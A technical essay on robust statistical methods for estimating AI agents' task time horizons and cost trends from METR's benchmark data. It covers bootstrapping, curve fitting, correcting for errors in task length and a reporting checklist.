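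Even when total computing time is fixed, the result depends on how the tester divides it. *Infrathon* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 six problems in making AI software run faster, and compared one long run with the best of several short runs that used the same total computing time. The long run did better on all six problems for Astra, but on only three for Claude, whose short runs did better on the other three. A test that used only short runs would therefore have understated what Astra could do with the same computing time.

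## Methods that make the estimates more robust

No single method fixes all of these problems. Changing the shape of the fitted curve won't help much if four unusual tasks raise a model's horizon, and it won't correct the label on a four-hour task that METR has listed as 16 hours. Analysts have a separate remedy for each problem, but some remedies make another problem worse.

### Deleting and redrawing tasks

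The simplest check is to refit the curve repeatedly, leaving out a different family of related tasks each time. For METR's suite, this takes 79 refits per model and very little computing. The analyst can start by examining the family whose removal changes the horizon most. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, applied the same check to whole benchmarks. Removing any one benchmark left the doubling time within its error bars.

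Deleting one task family at a time can miss an effect that several families share. The four RE-Bench tasks that raised Opus 4.6's horizon appear to belong to four different families, so deleting any one family would leave the other three tasks in place. METR found the effect only because it removed all the public tasks together. It therefore makes sense to delete tasks by source and by subject as well, although each extra grouping adds another chance of finding a large change by luck.

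METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap to produce a confidence interval, which deletion tests don't provide. In each round, it resamples the 79 task families, then the tasks within each drawn family, then the attempts within each task. It then recalculates the weights and refits the curve. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

Redrawing only the attempts would make the interval far too narrow. Suppose a model passes all eight attempts at five long tasks and fails all eight at five others. Every time the program redraws the attempts, the success rate is exactly 50%, so the interval has zero width. If the program redraws the ten tasks instead, the success rate typically varies by about 16 percentage points. METR's data are close to this extreme, since models usually pass all their attempts at a task or fail all of them.

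Adding long tasks narrows the interval. METR reports that the upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon on TH1 and 2.3 times on TH1.1. METR draws the suites separately for each model, which is fine for a single model's interval. An analyst comparing two models should draw each suite once, refit both models to it and record the ratio of their horizons, so that much of the shared error cancels.

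A trend also depends on which models it includes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, randomly resampled the models 10,000 times and refitted the trend each time. The resulting uncertainty bands cover variation between models but not uncertainty in METR's tasks. A forecast needs a single interval that covers both, and readers can easily mistake two separate intervals for a combined one.

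Weighting tasks by family size limits the influence of near-copies. Nguyen and Fithian compare three rules. Counting every task equally gives a family of sixteen tasks sixteen times the weight of a single-task family, and the result describes a task picked at random. If every family counts equally, the two have the same weight and the result describes a random family. METR's square-root rule is a compromise that gives the larger family four times the weight. Removing the weights changes METR's horizons by less than 10%. The drawback of weighting is that one-off tasks, including the RE-Bench tasks, gain influence.

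Capping task length limits the error from labels that are much too long. When METR relabelled every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task and refitted the curves, recent models' horizons fell by 10 to 15%, or three to four weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. Some fall was inevitable because shorter labels mean shorter horizons, so its modest size is fairly reassuring. The cap is a useful check but would be a poor permanent rule, because it doesn't correct a two-hour task labelled as six hours and it discards the difference between a day's work and a 30-hour project.

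### Changing the curve

METR's usual fit gives each model its own slope, which a few odd failures on easy tasks can make too shallow. METR tried eleven alternatives on Opus 4.6, of these main kinds:

| Alternative | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Fixed slope | Uses one value of *β* for every model |
| Reliability ceiling | Multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that no task is a certain pass |
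| Cauchy curve | Approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly |
| Weibull curve | Treats a failure like a death in a medical survival study |
| Least squares | Penalises the squared error, so one surprising failure costs less |
| Non-parametric fits | Follow the success rates at similar task lengths without a set formula |

The choice of curve matters a lot for easy tasks. Where the logistic curve predicts a 0.1% chance of failure, a Cauchy curve with the same slope parameter predicts almost 5%. Because the Cauchy curve gives failures on these tasks a higher probability, an occasional one has little effect on the fit.

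Across the reasonable methods, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon, by up to 35%, and many raised the 80% horizon, in some cases doubling it. These differences are small compared with the published interval of 5 to 66 hours.

METR used cross-validation to choose between the curves, testing each one on data not used to fit it. For each model and task family, METR refitted the curve without that family and then predicted the model's success on the family's tasks. It held out whole families because a near-copy of a task left in the data would make the prediction too easy. The fixed-slope curve had the smallest errors on both of METR's measures, so estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information.

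Nguyen and Fithian got the same result by dividing the families into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. One common slope beat separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures. A flexible curve shared by all the models did better still, on all 12. METR had tried flexible curves without success, probably because it fitted a separate one to each model.

Most of the improvement was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the fits are nearly the same for the strongest models. Cross-validation is also weak evidence about which curve is best at the frontier. Most held-out tasks are short, so a curve can have the smallest average error and still be wrong at 12 hours.

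A common slope *β* also makes the 80% horizon the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the two horizons have the same doubling time by construction. Their agreement then provides no extra evidence for the trend.

In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, Gulyas (2026) prefers isotonic regression, which assumes only that the success rate never rises as tasks get longer. For 18 models, this method had 8% lower cross-validated squared error than METR's logistic curve and gave a doubling time of 130 days instead of 121. But isotonic fits were not among the best in METR's test. The results may differ because the analyses split the data differently, since flexible curves benefit most when related tasks appear in both the training and test data.

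The flexibility of an isotonic curve also has drawbacks. The curve is a series of steps, so the point where it crosses 50% can jump when one result changes. The ordinary bootstrap doesn't work properly for such a curve, so Gulyas instead draws smaller samples of size n^(2/3), which for 228 tasks would be only 37.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk of failure throughout, can produce exactly the same curve as a risk that declines as a model gets further into a task. A good fit therefore doesn't show why models fail. Some analysts fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and concluded that the risk declines within a task, but the curves can't support that conclusion.

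The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 also concerned the slope. Until then, METR's program had chosen the curve that maximised

C × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

with C set to 10. The log-likelihood measures how probable the curve makes the observed results, and METR had meant to maximise that alone. Subtracting a penalty such as *β*² is called regularisation. It is a standard way to stop a fit from following noise, but here it pulled every slope towards zero, as if task length might not matter.

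A flatter curve still has to predict about the right number of passes overall, so it pivots around the middle of the data. Strong models' curves cross 50% at tasks longer than the pivot, and weak models' curves at shorter ones. Flattening moves both crossings away from the pivot. The mistake therefore lengthened the strongest models' 50% horizons and shortened the weakest models', which made progress look slightly faster than it was. It also generally lowered 80% horizons.

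METR fixed the mistake by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible and lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Pulling the slopes towards their average would have been more sensible than pulling them towards zero. When METR tried this, the predictions kept improving as the pull became stronger. In the limit, all models have the same slope, which gives the fixed-slope curve.

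### Correcting for errors in task length

None of these curves allows for errors in the task lengths. METR's main attempt to do so uses SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which deliberately adds more error to the task lengths, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to estimate the horizon with no errors.

METR started from its estimates of the existing errors. On the natural logarithmic scale, it put their standard deviation at 1.05 for a length that a researcher had estimated and 0.78/√*n* for the geometric mean of *n* successful human timings. It then chose a noise level *λ* and made 200 copies of the data, adding random errors with *λ* times the existing variance. After fitting a horizon to every copy and repeating this for other values of *λ*, METR fitted the formula

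horizon with added noise = observed horizon × e^(b·λ)

At *λ* = 0, this is the observed horizon. Setting *λ* = −1 removes the amount of noise METR believes the data contain, so the corrected horizon is the observed horizon times e^(−b).

For Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. This implies that *b* is about 0.45, so doubling the variance of the errors lengthened the horizon by about 57% on average. Individual copies varied widely, with 95% of the results at roughly that noise level falling between no change and an increase of 150%. An increase of 150% would imply a correction that lowers the horizon by 60%, which matches the top of METR's range of 0 to 60%.

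METR also combined the correction with other curves:

| Curve | Opus 4.6, uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Fixed slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 5.6 hours |

(The last three uncorrected figures were calculated from METR's rounded percentages.) The highest estimate is 43% above the lowest before the correction and 15% above it afterwards, so errors in task length may explain much of the disagreement between curves. But all four corrections rely on the same assumptions about the errors, so their agreement doesn't show that the estimate of about seven hours is right. Removing the public tasks still lowers every corrected estimate by roughly a quarter or more, so the choice of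 tasks now matters more than the choice of curve.

When METR used SIMEX with one of the non-parametric curves, the added noise sometimes produced a fit that never fell to 50%, so METR could not calculate a corrected 50% horizon.

Another approach is to replace the researchers' estimates of human time with better ones. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates a task's difficulty from which models pass it. It then relates difficulty to the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks and uses that relationship to predict times for tasks that have no recorded human times. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, 92.3% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the recorded human times.

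Using such predictions for METR's longest tasks would be partly circular. If new models happened to do well on a 16-hour task, the method would estimate a shorter length for it, and passing it would count for less. A few more human timings would avoid this, but they are expensive.

### Allowing tasks of the same length to differ

METR's fit predicts the same success rate for every task of a given length. Item-response models drop this assumption. They come from educational testing, where they separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In the common two-parameter version,

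log(odds of a pass) = a · (ability − difficulty)

where *a* is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The analysis in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* makes a task's difficulty depend on the logarithm of human time plus a random amount of its own.

The analysis is also Bayesian. It starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown, called a prior, and updates them all together from the data. Uncertainty about a task's difficulty therefore carries through to the estimates of the models' abilities and the trend, unlike in METR's two-stage fit.

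One standard deviation in the unexplained differences in difficulty is equivalent to a 4.7-fold change in task length. For example, a one-hour task that is one standard deviation harder than usual is about as hard for AI as a typical 4.7-hour task.

This matters most for 80% horizons. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing a one-hour task of ordinary difficulty, and its slope *β* is 1. Its chance is 46% on a one-hour task as hard as an ordinary task 4.7 times longer, and 95% on a one-hour task as easy as an ordinary task 4.7 times shorter. If the three kinds are equally common, the average success rate is 74%, so the model's 80% horizon for a randomly chosen task is less than an hour. If its chance on the ordinary task were 50% instead, the easier and harder tasks would balance, and the average would stay at 50%.

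The post concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. METR's researchers replied that their curve already uses results from both easy and hard tasks, so it comes closer to the average for a random task than to the result for an ordinary one. The post's author accepted that METR doesn't calculate the horizon for an ordinary task. A statistician who works with METR had meanwhile built another Bayesian model, which produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The models probably disagree partly because the second one treated timed and estimated tasks separately. Pooling them makes errors in the estimated lengths look like real differences in difficulty.

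The post also compared four growth curves: a steady exponential, two that accelerate and one that levels off. Their scores for predicting held-out results differed by at most about six points, too little to choose between them, and their average squared errors were practically the same. The curve that levels off almost never reaches a one-month horizon, while the other three all reach it eventually. A Bayesian forecast can average the four, but the result depends heavily on how likely the forecaster thought each curve was beforehand.

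In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec found that the errors of METR's curve tended to be similar within groups of models and within groups of tasks. Treating a long task as a chain of necessary steps removed the pattern among models but not among tasks. If those groups of tasks cut across METR's task families, resampling by family understates the uncertainty.

More complex models are also harder to explain and check. METR has suggested that its 80% horizons would improve if it fitted a smooth curve in which the success rate can only fall as tasks get longer, but it has not used one, partly because a simpler model is easier to understand. That is a reasonable priority for a chart with so many readers, as long as a more flexible analysis appears alongside it.

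### Comparing costs on equal terms

Analysts have tested ways to make cost-trend estimates more robust much less, and most of these methods are ordinary precautions. One is to give every model the same tasks. In METR's model-training contest, every model started from the same highly optimised program and had the same spending limit. Even so, some results were noise. The Decoder reports that apparent gains by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared on careful checking. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, respectively.

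On a suite with many tasks, the comparison should cover every task that all the models attempted, including failed attempts. Restricting it to tasks that all the models passed would leave mostly easy ones and hide the cost of running newer models on harder tasks.

Analysts can also fix the hourly cost and compare the horizons that models reach within it. On Ord's cost curves, they draw a line of constant hourly cost and find the longest horizon at which each model's curve meets it. At about $13 an hour, Grok 4 reached its full horizon of more than an hour and GPT-5 reached only 45 minutes, although GPT-5 had the longer horizon when cost was not limited.

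Comparing models at the same hourly cost prevents a model from appearing better only because METR let it spend more per hour. This requires results for every model at several budgets, and each model should be told its budget in advance. The analyst should also repeat the comparison at several hourly costs, since the ranking can change. The result still depends on accurate prices. If METR's price for GPT-5 was too high, GPT-5 could have reached a longer horizon for the same $13.

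Analysts should report medians alongside totals because the two reflect different tasks. Three-quarters of the tasks with human times in TH1.1 are shorter than 1.3 hours, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. A median cost ratio for the suite therefore mainly reflects short tasks, while a total can come almost entirely from a few long ones, as in the six-task example. If the two differ much, analysts should report costs separately for each range of task lengths.

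Analysts should give the date of each price they use. They can report both launch and current prices but shouldn't mix them in one trend. Publishing the numbers of new, repeated and written tokens would let anyone recalculate the cost after the next price cut.

Median-slope regression, also known as the Theil–Sen estimator, takes the median slope over all pairs of points, which can protect a trend from a single odd model. Suppose six models appear three months apart, and the recorded price of the first is much too high:

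| Release month | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly cost | $40 | $10 | $12 | $14 | $17 | $20 |

An ordinary least-squares fit to the logarithms of these costs gives a fall of 18% a year. Of the 15 pairs of models, the five that include the first model show costs falling over time, and the other ten show them rising. The median of the 15 slopes is a rise of 96% a year, close to the annual doubling that least squares gives without the first model.

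The method tolerates at most one bad point with six models and at most five with 20. It also doesn't show whether a point is bad. If the first model did cost $40 an hour, costs fell sharply before they began to rise, and the median slope doesn't reflect that fall.

Repeating the fit for every plausible reference model shows how much the estimate depends on that choice. Least squares gives a fall of 18% a year when the comparison starts from the first model, but a doubling when it starts from the second or third. Starting from the first model and leaving out the last gives a fall of 42%. The direction of the trend therefore depends on the $40 price, which the analyst can then check. The analyst should choose the rule for which models count as plausible before seeing the results, for example every model that was the best available at its release.

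### When stability removes the evidence

Many of these methods make an estimate more stable by reducing the influence of unusual points, but at the frontier those points may be the only direct evidence. Without the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1, the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 would exceed the length of every remaining task and depend entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

As Lee explains, METR needs failures to put an upper limit on a model's ability. Long tasks provide many of those failures, so removing long tasks or giving them little weight can make the upper limit less certain, even if the estimate varies less between analyses.

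Removing tasks that every existing model fails can make it harder to see when a new model moves ahead, even though these tasks, like those that every model passes, don't help to rank the existing models. Zhao also shows that selecting tasks by how other models did on them can bias an analysis of repeated attempts.

METR warns that estimates of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable, so *The Customer Is the Builder* omits models with such horizons from its trend. But this excludes some of the newest models, which might reveal a change in the trend. Treating their horizons as "at least 16 hours" would keep the reliable part of the information, but requires a fitting method that accepts lower limits.

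Reanalysis can't replace missing tasks. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. The bootstrap measures this uncertainty only for tasks like those already in the suite. It can't sample 60-hour projects that haven't been written, or show how models would do on work without an automatic scorer.

### A reporting checklist

A published estimate of a time horizon or cost trend should:

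- give the number of tasks and families in each range of lengths, and how many have human times
- give an interval from redrawing families, then tasks, then attempts
- report the largest change from deleting one family, and from deleting each group of related families
- show the horizon with a common slope and with at least one other curve
- show the effect of capping or correcting the longest task lengths
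- say how many attempts the testers excluded or rescored, and why
- report the trend for every plausible first and last model
- compare models on the same tasks and at several fixed hourly costs
- give median and total costs, including failures, with token counts and the date of the prices
- mark horizons beyond the suite's reliable range as lower limits
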